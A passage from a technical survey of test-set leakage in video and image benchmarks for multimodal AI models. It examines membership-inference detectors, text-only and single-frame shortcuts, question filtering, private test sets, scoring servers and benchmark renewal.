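Only the NExT-QA test takes its training videos and outside videos from the same dataset, and in that test the method is barely better than guessing. In the test with the highest AUC, the training videos average 160 seconds and the outside videos average 934. Sixteen frames from each video are therefore about 10 seconds apart in the training videos and 58 seconds apart in the outside videos. This difference could change the effect of reversing the frames, whether or not the model has trained on the video.

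Research on images gives good reason to suspect such differences. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) separated the training images in an earlier membership test from the outside images with an AUC of 0.949, without using the model under test, because the two groups looked different. They then built a test with closely matched groups, on which ten existing methods, not including Vid-SME, scored between 0.407 and 0.527.

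A method that needs only the model's written answers has a similar weakness. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ask a model to describe a video at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They expect descriptions of training videos to drift further from the reference caption at the higher temperature. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) gives this idea some support, since high temperatures disproportionately hurt the performance of small text models that had trained on test questions.

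The method reached an AUC of 0.68 and classified 63% of videos correctly. Song, Cao and colleagues matched the two groups by length and allowed for motion, but the groups came from different datasets, each with its own captions. A model trained on one dataset may describe any video in the style of that dataset's captions, which would bring its descriptions closer to those captions even for videos it never trained on.

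Error rates like these are too high to pick out a few leaked clips. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 videos were in the training data, and Vid-SME performs as it did on NExT-QA. It would correctly flag about 5 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950. If all 1,000 had leaked, it would flag about 106, clearly more than the 50 expected for a model trained on none of them. But to establish that expected number, the tester needs similar videos that were definitely not in training, and these are hard to identify when the training data are secret.

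Even a perfect detection method would show only which videos the model had trained on, not how much they raised its score. That also depends on the text that came with the videos and on whether the model could have answered correctly without training on them.

### Editing a video instead of a picture

The two membership methods were built for video, but MM-Detect and the semantic-perturbation test were developed on still images. Shuffling answer options doesn't alter the footage, so a tester could apply it to video questions immediately, though it would have the same weaknesses.

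Changing what a video shows is much harder. To turn a speed limit of 35 into 45, an editor has to change the sign in every frame where it is legible. If one clear shot of the old sign remains, a question about the speed limit has two defensible answers. The soundtrack may need editing too, since a passenger may read the sign aloud. *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) judges edited videos by whether the intended change appears, everything else stays the same, and the picture is clear and consistent over time. A leakage test would need edits that meet all these criteria, or a model that never trained on the clips might fail because of a bad edit.

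Tools for such edits already exist, though their developers built them for other purposes. *Taming Hallucinations* (2025) describes one that selects an object, marks the area it covers, alters it with a video-editing model and uses votes from several other models to check whether the edit worked. *CounterVid* (2026) starts from a single frame and generates a different action that could plausibly follow.

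A simpler option for questions about the order of events is to rearrange whole segments. *ViTAL-X* (2026) does this with instructional videos and rewrites the captions to match. No frames need editing, and a memorised answer to "What does the cook do after slicing the onion?" can become wrong. But the new order may make little sense, for example if the cook now serves the dish before frying the onion. A clean model that relies partly on common sense could then get the question wrong, and its lower score would look like leakage.

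## Can a model answer without watching the video?

A model can often answer correctly without watching the video. *KAIROS* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 54.8% of 500 Video-MME questions without the videos, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Keeping the test clips out of training may do little to prevent this, because a model can work out many of the answers without having trained on the clips.

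### Ways to be right without following the video

Suppose a benchmark asks, "What does the cook do after slicing the onion?" A model could pick "fries it" for several reasons:

| Source of the answer | Example | Does it help with new questions? |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Cooks usually fry an onion after slicing it | Yes, if the video shows what usually happens |
| Wording of the options | The other three options have nothing to do with cooking | Yes, if the new options are just as careless |
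| Patterns across questions | "Fries it" is the answer to most of the benchmark's onion questions | Yes, within this benchmark or a similar one |
| A single frame | The middle frame shows sliced onions in a pan | Yes, if one picture is enough |
| Memory of a leaked item | The model trained on this question and its answer | No |

Only memory depends on leakage. The others would work on a video that somebody filmed yesterday.

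A text-only score can't separate these causes. Take two invented benchmarks, each with 1,000 four-option questions. On one, a model answers 400 questions from general knowledge and guesses the other 600. On the other, it has memorised 400 leaked answers and guesses the rest. Both scores are

$$\frac{400 + 0.25 \times 600}{1000} = 55\%.$$

Leaked questions don't account for all of the text-only score on Video-MME. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports that PLLaVA-34B, which came out shortly before Video-MME, scored 37.0% without the videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer, so its higher score could come from wider knowledge, memorised questions or both.

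### Text-only scores on ten benchmarks

Ming and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 500 questions from each of nine existing benchmarks and from their own, KAIROS-Bench, without the video and with the answer options shuffled. They call the model's margin over chance "leakage", but it measures how much the text alone helps, whatever the reason.

Chance differs between benchmarks because they offer different numbers of options. To allow for this, suppose that the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. With chance accuracy $c$ and text-only score $s$,

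$$s = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

| Benchmark | Chance | Text-only score | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema (first-person videos) | 20.0% | 53.6% | 42% |
| CG-Bench (long videos) | 14.6% | 50.2% | 42% |
| Video-MME | 25.0% | 54.8% | 40% |
| HourVideo (very long videos) | 20.0% | 39.0% | 24% |
| MVBench | 28.5% | 41.0% | 18% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 37.4% | 17% |
| KAIROS-Bench | 25.0% | 34.6% | 13% |

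These shares are rough, since a model that can only rule out one or two options also scores above chance.

KAIROS-Bench did best partly because its developers gave each draft question to five language models without the video and deleted it if at least three answered correctly. This removed 19,430 of 25,707 questions, or 76%, while guessing would have removed about 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the five, so an equally strong model that wasn't used in the filtering would probably score higher than its 34.6%. Gemini still beat chance because a question it answered correctly was deleted only if at least two of the other models also answered it correctly.

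An average can also hide groups of questions that a model can often answer without the video. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) replaced the videos with a black screen, and accuracy was still 86% on MVBench's scene-transition questions, compared with 28% on questions about changes in an object's state. The correct answers to the scene-transition questions were spread fairly evenly across the option letters, so favouring one letter can't explain most of the success. Lee attributes the high accuracy to wording that gives the answer away.

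A small difference between the scores with and without video doesn't always mean the text is enough. On Video-MME's temporal reasoning questions, Lee's three main models gained at most 9 points from the video, but this may be because they were bad at following the events.

Sometimes a model can score nearly as well without the question or the video. Song and colleagues, whose audit of 115 benchmarks also found the shared footage described earlier, gave Claude Opus 5 only the answer options. On 17 benchmarks, Claude came within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the video, though some of these were so hard that Gemini scored close to chance. On another 13, a model given the question and options but not the video came within five points.

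The problem is more common in newer benchmarks. Of the benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, 34% failed when models were given no images, compared with 19% of older ones. These figures include five more benchmarks where the answers to other questions were enough. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now write many of the questions, leave recurring patterns in the answers.

### What the Video-Oasis figure counts

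*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of the 24,416 questions in 14 benchmarks are solvable "without visual input or temporal context" (55% in a later version of the paper). Most of these questions do need some visual information, but they count as solvable because they can be answered without temporal context.

The team ran six tests, with three models in each, and flagged a question if all three models answered it correctly in at least one test:

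| What the models received | Questions flagged | Flagged by this test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 2,751 | 362 |
| A transcript of the speech | 1,685 | 301 |
| Captions for eight segments of the video | 6,703 | 1,308 |
| The middle frame | 5,882 | 847 |
| Up to 128 frames in random order | 8,280 | 1,758 |
| Separate frames, matched to the options by similarity | 4,309 | 1,394 |

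The text-only test flagged 11% of the questions, and the shuffled-frame test flagged 34%. But a model given 128 shuffled frames still has most of the visual information and lacks only their order. The shuffled-frame test would flag "What colour is the car?", although nobody can answer it reliably without a picture.

Shuffling can also flag questions that do depend on order. A model given one frame of a whole onion and another of a sliced onion can work out which came first, even when the frames are shuffled. Human reviewers restored 804 of the 1,758 questions that only the shuffling test had flagged. The 54% figure reflects this correction, but it also seems to include 410 questions that reviewers discarded as ambiguous.

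Requiring three correct answers limits the role of luck without removing it. If the models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all three would be right in at least one of six tests is

$$1 - \left(1 - 0.25^3\right)^6 \approx 9\%.$$

Real models often prefer the same option, right or wrong, which makes lucky agreement more likely. Lim and colleagues also report that 92.7% of questions are solvable if only one model has to answer correctly. That figure is almost uninformative, because 18 independent guesses would include a correct one 99.4% of the time.

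Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 29.2%, barely above chance, on the questions that survived the filter. But three of the filtering tests used Qwen2.5-VL, so the filter removed many questions because that model had answered them correctly. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-4o was used in the filtering. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7%, but GPT-4o scored only 27.5%, so the remaining questions are probably hard for other reasons too.

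### One frame, or just a list of objects

*Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?* (2025) gave GPT-4o only the middle frame of each video, without sound, and counted a question as solvable if the model answered correctly in two separate runs. About 80% of TempCompass questions were solvable this way, even though that benchmark is meant to test whether models understand events over time. In WorldSense, only 4% were. Some of the 80% will be luck, since a model that guesses correctly once may well repeat the guess.

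*Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a list of visible objects is enough for action recognition and retrieval. One model described eight frames from each clip, and another reduced the descriptions to lists such as "person, stage, wall, curtain". A text-matching model then had to pick the right action or caption using only these lists. The lists also reveal something about the setting, through words such as "stage" and "wall".

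Lists of objects were enough to identify the action in 63.3% of the clips in UCF101, a dataset of 101 human actions. Lists of verbs were enough for only 50.8%. On MSR-VTT, object lists gave an R@1 (the share of queries for which the correct match ranks first) of 32.1%, compared with 10.5% for verb lists.

Some of these associations are common sense, such as a piano suggesting "playing piano". Others are specific to the dataset. If clips of people applying make-up often have flowers in the background, a model can learn to treat flowers as a clue. When the team trained a simple classifier on object lists from UCF101's training clips, accuracy on the test clips rose from 63.3% to 80.3%. Some of that rise may come from learning how the dataset uses its labels, but the rise doesn't require any test clips to have leaked.

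Shvetsova and colleagues then removed every test clip that nine versions of the object-only method all got right. This removed 73% of UCF101, 55% of Kinetics-400 and 28% of MSR-VTT, but only 7% of Something-Something v2, a collection of simple hand actions designed to make objects and backgrounds less useful as clues. The filter removed 6% of YouCook2, though that dataset's large candidate pool makes any description less likely to find the right clip.

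One version of VideoMamba, a video model, scored 33.3% on the full MSR-VTT test and 23.0% on the reduced one. Removing easy clips lowers almost any model's score, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had ignored the action.

### Training a text-only model on the test questions

Running a model without the video reveals what it can already answer, but not what it could learn from the benchmark's own patterns. To measure that, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, train a text-only model on part of the test and ask it to predict the rest:

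1. They divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. They train Qwen2-7B, a language model, on the questions, options and answers in four parts, without any images or video.
3. The trained model answers the questions in the remaining part.
4. They start again with a fresh copy of the model and leave out a different part, until every question has a prediction from a copy that didn't train on it.

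The increase in the model's score after this training measures what it learned from other questions in the test. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. Numerical answers receive partial credit for being close.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (sizes, distances and positions in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
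| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Most of the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from templates, and their answers are easy to predict. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases. VSI-Bench also asks for the sizes of household objects, and some of these, such as dishwashers, vary so little that a model can guess the answer without watching the video.

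GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, but training on other MMMU questions barely helped Qwen2-7B do the same. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly relies on knowledge from its earlier training. They can't distinguish such knowledge from memorised MMMU questions with this method, because a model would have acquired both before the new training began.

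Questions about the same room can end up in different parts, much as clips from one video appear in both the training and test sets of MSR-VTT's 1k-A split. Keeping each VSI-Bench room within one part reduced the gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the patterns hold across rooms.

The designers train copies of Qwen2-7B on the test answers to measure how predictable their questions are, preferably before they release the benchmark. Training on test answers normally makes a score worthless as evidence about new clips, but the designers aren't using this score to evaluate Qwen2-7B, and they don't enter the trained copies in any comparison of models. The training would become leakage if a developer built a new model from one of those copies and reported its score on the same benchmark.

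### What happens when the predictable questions go

The method scores each question separately, so a designer can find the most predictable ones and rewrite them, vary their answers, delete them or decide that they are fair. Brown and colleagues also made a smaller version of VSI-Bench, using deletion rules they wrote by hand. These rules removed questions with typical answers, such as an object size close to the average for that kind of object, and left 2,362 of the 5,130 questions.

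One version of LLaVA-Video-7B was trained on 10,000 questions that used the original benchmark's templates but were about other rooms. This training raised its score on that benchmark by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. The training used no test footage, so removing leaked clips would not have prevented either increase.

| Questions | With video | Without video | Difference |
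|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| The 2,362 that remained | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, so the choice of questions mattered. An automatic method that repeatedly removed the most predictable questions and remeasured the rest raised the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions where the training had helped most was no better than removing 100 at random.

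The gap between scores with and without video grew much larger for only two of the seven models tested on the smaller VSI-Bench, the two that had scored highest without video. For the other five, the gap changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. The rules also changed what the benchmark covers by removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

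Different detectors also flag different questions. The text-only model and a simpler statistical method each selected 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal, but only about 19 questions were in both sets. Brown and colleagues conclude that "there is no single correct pruned set".

### Some predictable questions are fair

General knowledge helps a model give the right answer users want when a cooking video is dark or shaky. For example, most cooks who slice an onion go on to fry it. A benchmark without predictable questions has too many cooks who do something odd, so it is a poor guide to ordinary videos. Shvetsova and colleagues similarly argue that recognising objects is part of understanding a video, so a test that rewards it isn't necessarily bad.

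Filtering also selects for questions that the filtering models get wrong, and other models may still be able to answer some of these without the video. Song and colleagues built their 840-question test by removing, among others, every question that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from text alone. Without the video, that model scores 1.4% on the test, while Claude Opus 5 scores 21.3%.

The filter replaces one shortcut with a weaker one. Qwen3-VL-8B scores only 1.4% on the remaining questions when given just the text, so another model could rule out whichever answer Qwen3-VL-8B picks. On a question with four options, this would raise the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to nearly 33%.

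Wrong answer keys survive filtering too, because models tend to "fail" those questions. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 questions have a wrong key. If a filter removes 76% of the sound questions, as Ming and colleagues' did with their drafts, but none of the faulty ones, the share with a wrong key rises from 2% to

$$\frac{200}{0.24 \times 9{,}800 + 200} \approx 8\%.$$

Human review can catch many of these problems. Song and colleagues instead had Claude Opus 5 check the answers against the frames. This is much cheaper than human review, but it may favour questions that Claude can answer.

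Designers can avoid much of this by pairing videos instead of deleting questions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes benchmarks that use nearly identical videos with different answers. One cook might fry the onion while another, in the same kitchen, puts it in a salad. If both videos have the same question and options, a model that ignores the video has no basis for changing its answer. A model that always answers "fries it" gets half the questions right, but it scores zero if credit requires both answers in a pair to be correct. The benchmark can still include videos in which the cook does the most predictable thing.

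## How can a benchmark stay unseen after it is published?

A published benchmark stays unseen only if its builders withhold part of it or keep replacing it. Even then, most protections cover either the footage or the answers, and some work only for models that finished training before the benchmark came out.

| Protection | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld answers and a scoring server | Training on the official answers | Developers train on the test videos or label them by hand |
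| Fully private test set | Training on footage, questions or answers | The owner exposes the test by sending it to a developer's model |
| Videos filmed for the benchmark | Training on the footage before its release | Developers train on it afterwards |
| Videos newer than the training data | Training on the footage by existing models | A "new" video is a re-upload, or a later model trains on it |
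| New questions about old videos | Earlier training on those questions | Models have already trained on the footage |
| Published list of identifiers | Accidental training on the original uploads | Developers miss re-uploads or ignore the list |

### Purpose-made videos and a scoring server

Pătrăucean, Smaira and colleagues (2023) combined two of these protections in *Perception Test*. They wrote 37 scripts for short scenes that one person can perform with household items, such as hiding an object under one of several cups and shuffling them. About 100 people in different countries filmed the scenes, producing 11,609 videos that average 23 seconds. No model could have trained on this footage before its release.

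Each script has two to five versions, so the same question and options can have different correct answers in different videos. In one version of a tea-making scene, for example, the person pours from an empty kettle. Varying the answers makes the wording less useful as a clue, though some answers are still more common than others. Two video models that had not trained on the benchmark did no better than a program that picked whichever option was most often correct in eight training examples.

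The answers for 2,184 training videos and 5,900 validation videos are public. For the 3,525 test videos, developers can get a score only through a server, according to Google DeepMind (2022), which runs the benchmark. But the server protects only the answers, because Pătrăucean and colleagues also released the test videos. Entrants can download the videos, run their models and upload the predictions for scoring.

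A series of competitions has used the server. *Perception Test 2023* (2023) explains that each track had a validation phase and a test phase. Entrants had to state whether their model was fine-tuned, few-shot or zero-shot, and *Perception Test 2023* mentions a short report with each test submission. These rules make results easier to interpret, but they rely on entrants knowing and disclosing what their models were trained on.

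*Perception Test 2024* (2024) describes a second competition, with the same test videos and a new set of hour-long ones. Google DeepMind announced a third for 2025 on the *Perception Test* GitHub page. Training data collected today could therefore include test footage that has been available for years.

Withholding the answers doesn't stop people from working them out. The benchmark has 38,060 multiple-choice questions, so the test part should have about 11,600. In a trial with 30 people, the median time for 42 questions was half an hour, and accuracy was 91.4%. At that speed, one person could label the whole test part in

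$$\frac{11{,}600}{42} \times 0.5 \approx 140 \text{ hours}.$$

A server can also reveal its answers through the scores if it reports them exactly and allows unlimited attempts. When an entrant changes one answer to a three-option question and resubmits, the score rises if the new answer is right, falls if the old one was right, and stays the same if the third option is correct. Limits on submissions make this impractical, but teams can still choose the version of their model that happens to do best on the test. *The First Perception Test Challenge* reports 475 submissions.

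Videos made specifically for a benchmark can also be closely related to each other. Participants filmed about 116 videos each on average, and some recorded the same scene from two viewpoints. Pătrăucean and colleagues balanced the three parts by annotation type and camera motion, but that alone doesn't keep one person's videos in the same part.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

The owner of a fully private test set keeps the videos, questions and answers secret, tests the models and publishes only the scores. But some models run only on their developer's servers, so testing them means sending the developer the videos and questions, though not the answers.

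Private sets are also hard to audit, because outsiders can't read the questions to look for duplicates, wrong answers or giveaway wording. Song and colleagues could tell that two public benchmarks were probably the same because they could compare the questions.

Keeping a benchmark private may not delay its saturation, which is another benefit people hope for. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly, near the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically meaningful difference in saturation between 56 public and 4 private benchmarks, all of them text-only.

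They measured saturation with an index that compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right],$$

where SE is the estimated sampling error of the difference. The index is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors: older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less.

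Four private benchmarks are too few to show whether private benchmarks saturate less often than public ones. Even if half of all public benchmarks saturated and only a quarter of private ones did, there would be about a 26% chance that two or more of the four had saturated, which would be at least the public rate.

The index also depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the sampling error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. If the best model scores 90% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary sampling error, it would be 0.0005, which counts as very low. When they tried the ordinary error, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of them remained in the same saturation category.

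Saturation also differs from leakage. A benchmark can saturate without any leakage because models have mastered the task, while a leaked benchmark can still produce widely spread scores, especially if only some of the models trained on it. The study is therefore weak evidence that secrecy doesn't keep a benchmark useful for longer, and it isn't evidence that secrecy fails to prevent leakage.

### Rewriting old questions and pictures

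Builders can also alter the items in a public benchmark so that they no longer match any training copies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, did this for benchmarks of questions about still images. They changed each picture in one of three ways:

- **Adding an object.** GPT-4V suggests objects and positions that shouldn't affect the answer, and an image editor draws one in.
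- **Removing an object.** Another program outlines the objects, GPT-4V chooses one that isn't needed for the answer, and the editor removes it.
- **Extending the picture.** The editor adds new background around the edges.

Researchers have changed benchmark questions by replacing words with synonyms, rephrasing the sentence, or adding relevant or irrelevant text. For example, in "What type of flooring does the kitchen have?", "kitchen" might be replaced with "cookroom", or the question might follow a long passage about a cookbook.

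An altered test item is supposed to keep the same correct answer. A judge model, InternVL-2, compares the old and new versions and rejects any change that would make the answer wrong, such as adding a laptop that covers the animal the question asks about. If five attempts fail, the original item stays in the test. Twenty people checked 2,100 altered items and approved about 96% of the pictures and 97% of the questions.

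These are some results on MMBench, a general test of image understanding:

| Model | Object added, irrelevant text | Original | Object removed, relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.55% | 85.27% | 86.32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.04% | 82.36% | 85.17% |
| InternVL-2 | 78.00% | 86.78% | 88.17% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 73.82% | 78.30% | 83.06% |

The drops in the harder version may come from the distracting objects and text rather than from memorised pictures. If memorisation were the main cause, removing an object should also have lowered scores, but that change alone slightly raised most models' MMBench scores. The relevant text can also make a question too easy. In one example, the text describes the scene as an "indoor living space" and the question asks what type of environment the picture shows.

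Keeping the answer the same also limits the protection, because a model that recognises the item despite the changes can still give the answer it memorised. Park and colleagues' edited pictures avoid this by making the old answer wrong.

### Had 84% of a benchmark's images leaked?

To justify rewriting benchmarks, Yang and colleagues searched three training collections for images from three benchmarks. They counted an image as leaked if its CLIP similarity to any training image was above 0.9. Up to 84.46% of a benchmark's images had leaked by this measure, and for up to 33.13%, GPT-4 judged that the training image's caption also revealed the answer.

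Some of this overlap is probably real, because benchmark builders often take pictures from public collections. SEEDBench, one of the three benchmarks, took many of its images from CC3M, one of the collections searched. But Yang and colleagues chose the similarity cut-off of 0.9 because it indicated "high visual similarity" in their pilot experiments, and two different pictures of much the same thing can also score above it.

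The size of the search makes false matches much more likely. The largest collection had 100 million images. Suppose that only one unrelated pair in 54 million passed the cut-off, independently of the others. The chance that a test image would have at least one false match is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{54{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 84\%.$$

The same cut-off would miss many altered copies. On MMBench, the average similarity between an original picture and its edited version was 0.95 after removing an object, 0.88 after extending the picture and 0.82 after adding an object. A search could therefore match two photos of different beaches but miss a copy of one photo with an umbrella added. Readers can't treat the 84.46% as the share of images that leaked unless people check a sample of the matches.

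### New questions about existing videos

Fu and colleagues, who also built the VideoKR training set, applied a related idea to video. They started with 2,900 questions from three benchmarks of educational and professional videos. They gave three models each question with one random frame, and kept the 1,254 questions that none of the models answered correctly in all three attempts. Experts then wrote 746 new questions for videos whose questions had been removed, which brought the final benchmark, VideoKR-Eval, to 2,000 questions.

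Models that predate the benchmark cannot have memorised its 746 new questions, but they may have trained on the videos, which were already public, and even on the old questions about them. An old answer that identified the chemical in a flask could help with a new question about the reaction. The other 1,254 questions, 63% of the benchmark, are old and could have leaked with their answers. Separate scores for the old and new questions would show whether a model does unusually well on the old ones, though the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

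The new questions may also be easier to answer from one frame than the overall figures suggest. GPT-5.2 could reliably answer 10.7% of VideoKR-Eval this way, or about 214 questions. The old questions had already passed the one-frame test, so most of the 214 are probably new. If all of them are, GPT-5.2 could answer 29% of the new questions from one frame, which is still below its 49.7% on MMVU, one of the source benchmarks.

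### Replacing the whole test

Renewing a benchmark replaces both its questions and its pictures. An early example is LiveBench, part of the LMMs-Eval project by Zhang and colleagues. Each month, their system took screenshots of news sites and forums. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the text and described the important pictures, and models then wrote, revised and rated about 500 questions. The team kept 100 to 300 of these and removed unsuitable ones by hand.

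GPT-4o marked the answers and also came first in the September 2024 edition, with 92.0 points to GPT-4o mini's 91.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 90.3. With so few questions, these gaps could easily be due to chance. A model that marks answers may also favour those that resemble its own. A recent news page can also contain an old photograph.

*MMBench-Live*, published in July 2026, automates more of the process. It renews MMBench, so it still covers images, not video:

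1. A model studies a sample of the old questions for each task and notes recurring features, such as the many maps in questions about spatial relations.
2. The system collects new pictures from chosen websites, recent Flickr uploads and Google image searches limited to the past year.
3. For each search, another model checks the first ten results. If fewer than seven suit the task, a language model rewrites the search, up to a limit of three rounds.
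4. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write candidate questions, each with an answer and a step-by-step plan for finding it.
5. Specialised tools follow the plan and report what they find in the picture as text, such as the positions of objects or the words on a sign.
6. A language model that never receives the picture answers the question from these reports. The system keeps the question only if the two answers agree.

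This process produced about 5,900 questions in one to two hours for about $30. People checked three random samples, each a tenth of the items, and found that 96.06% of the answers were correct. At that rate, the full set would have about 230 wrong answers. In one case, the tools correctly located rows of toy cars at an angle, but the language model misidentified a row as a diagonal.

To look for memorisation, the team compared a model's confidence on original and reworded questions. Its confidence was higher on the original wording by 1.2 percentage points for MMBench, 0.6 points for MMBench-Live, and about 4 points for three sets of pictures edited in the style of Yang and colleagues. The team took this as a sign that renewal works better than editing. But editing a picture shouldn't strengthen a model's memory of the original question, so the larger gap probably has a cause other than memorisation.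 Rewording also seems to lower confidence slightly even without memorisation, since there was a 0.6-point gap on MMBench-Live's new questions.

### Comparing scores from different editions

A new edition can be easier or harder than the old one. DeepSeek-VL scored 83.04% on MMBench-Live, while Yang and colleagues reported a score of 78.30% for it on MMBench. The two teams may have tested the model differently, but the difference of nearly five points suggests that a higher score on a newer edition does not necessarily mean progress.

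The MMBench-Live team compared the rankings instead. Across six models, the rank correlation between the old and new editions was 0.83. This measure depends on $d$, the number of places each model moves:

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 0.83, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum d^2 = 6.$$

That would happen if the first and second models swapped places, as did the third and fourth, and the fifth and sixth. The two editions therefore broadly agree on which models are strong and which are weak, but may disagree on which is best. For individual tasks, the correlation was only 0.43.

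Running some of the same models on both editions gives a better comparison. Suppose an old model scores 70% on last year's edition and 74% on this year's. A new model that scores 78% this year is four points ahead of the old one, rather than the eight points suggested by comparing scores from different years. If the old model had trained on last year's test, its 70% would be too high and the new edition would be even easier than it seems. The four-point lead wouldn't change, because both scores come from this year's edition.

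### Re-uploads, cost and identifier lists

Old footage can have a recent upload date. Someone may have re-posted a ten-year-old cooking video last week, so benchmark builders need to search for older copies before they use it. Even a new video may have been posted before some models' developers stopped collecting training data. If builders accept anything from the past year, a video posted eleven months ago could be in the training data of a model whose developers stopped collecting six months ago. Builders have to compare each video's date with each model's data cutoff, which many developers don't publish.

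Renewing a video benchmark is also likely to cost more than $30 an edition, because videos take more computing to process than single pictures and take people longer to check. Fu and colleagues spent about $70,400 on running models for VideoKR and VideoKR-Eval, not counting what they paid their experts. Most of that went on about 315,000 training questions, but it still comes to around 22 cents per question, compared with half a cent for MMBench-Live.

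Publishing a list of video identifiers takes almost no effort. Some benchmarks, such as MMVU, give the YouTube identifiers of their videos, which made the first step of Fu and colleagues' filtering possible. But a dishonest developer could also use such a list to find the test videos and train on them. Builders of a private test could instead publish a hash of each identifier, so that developers could check their own collections without receiving a readable list. A dishonest developer could still use any matches to pick out the test videos it already had.
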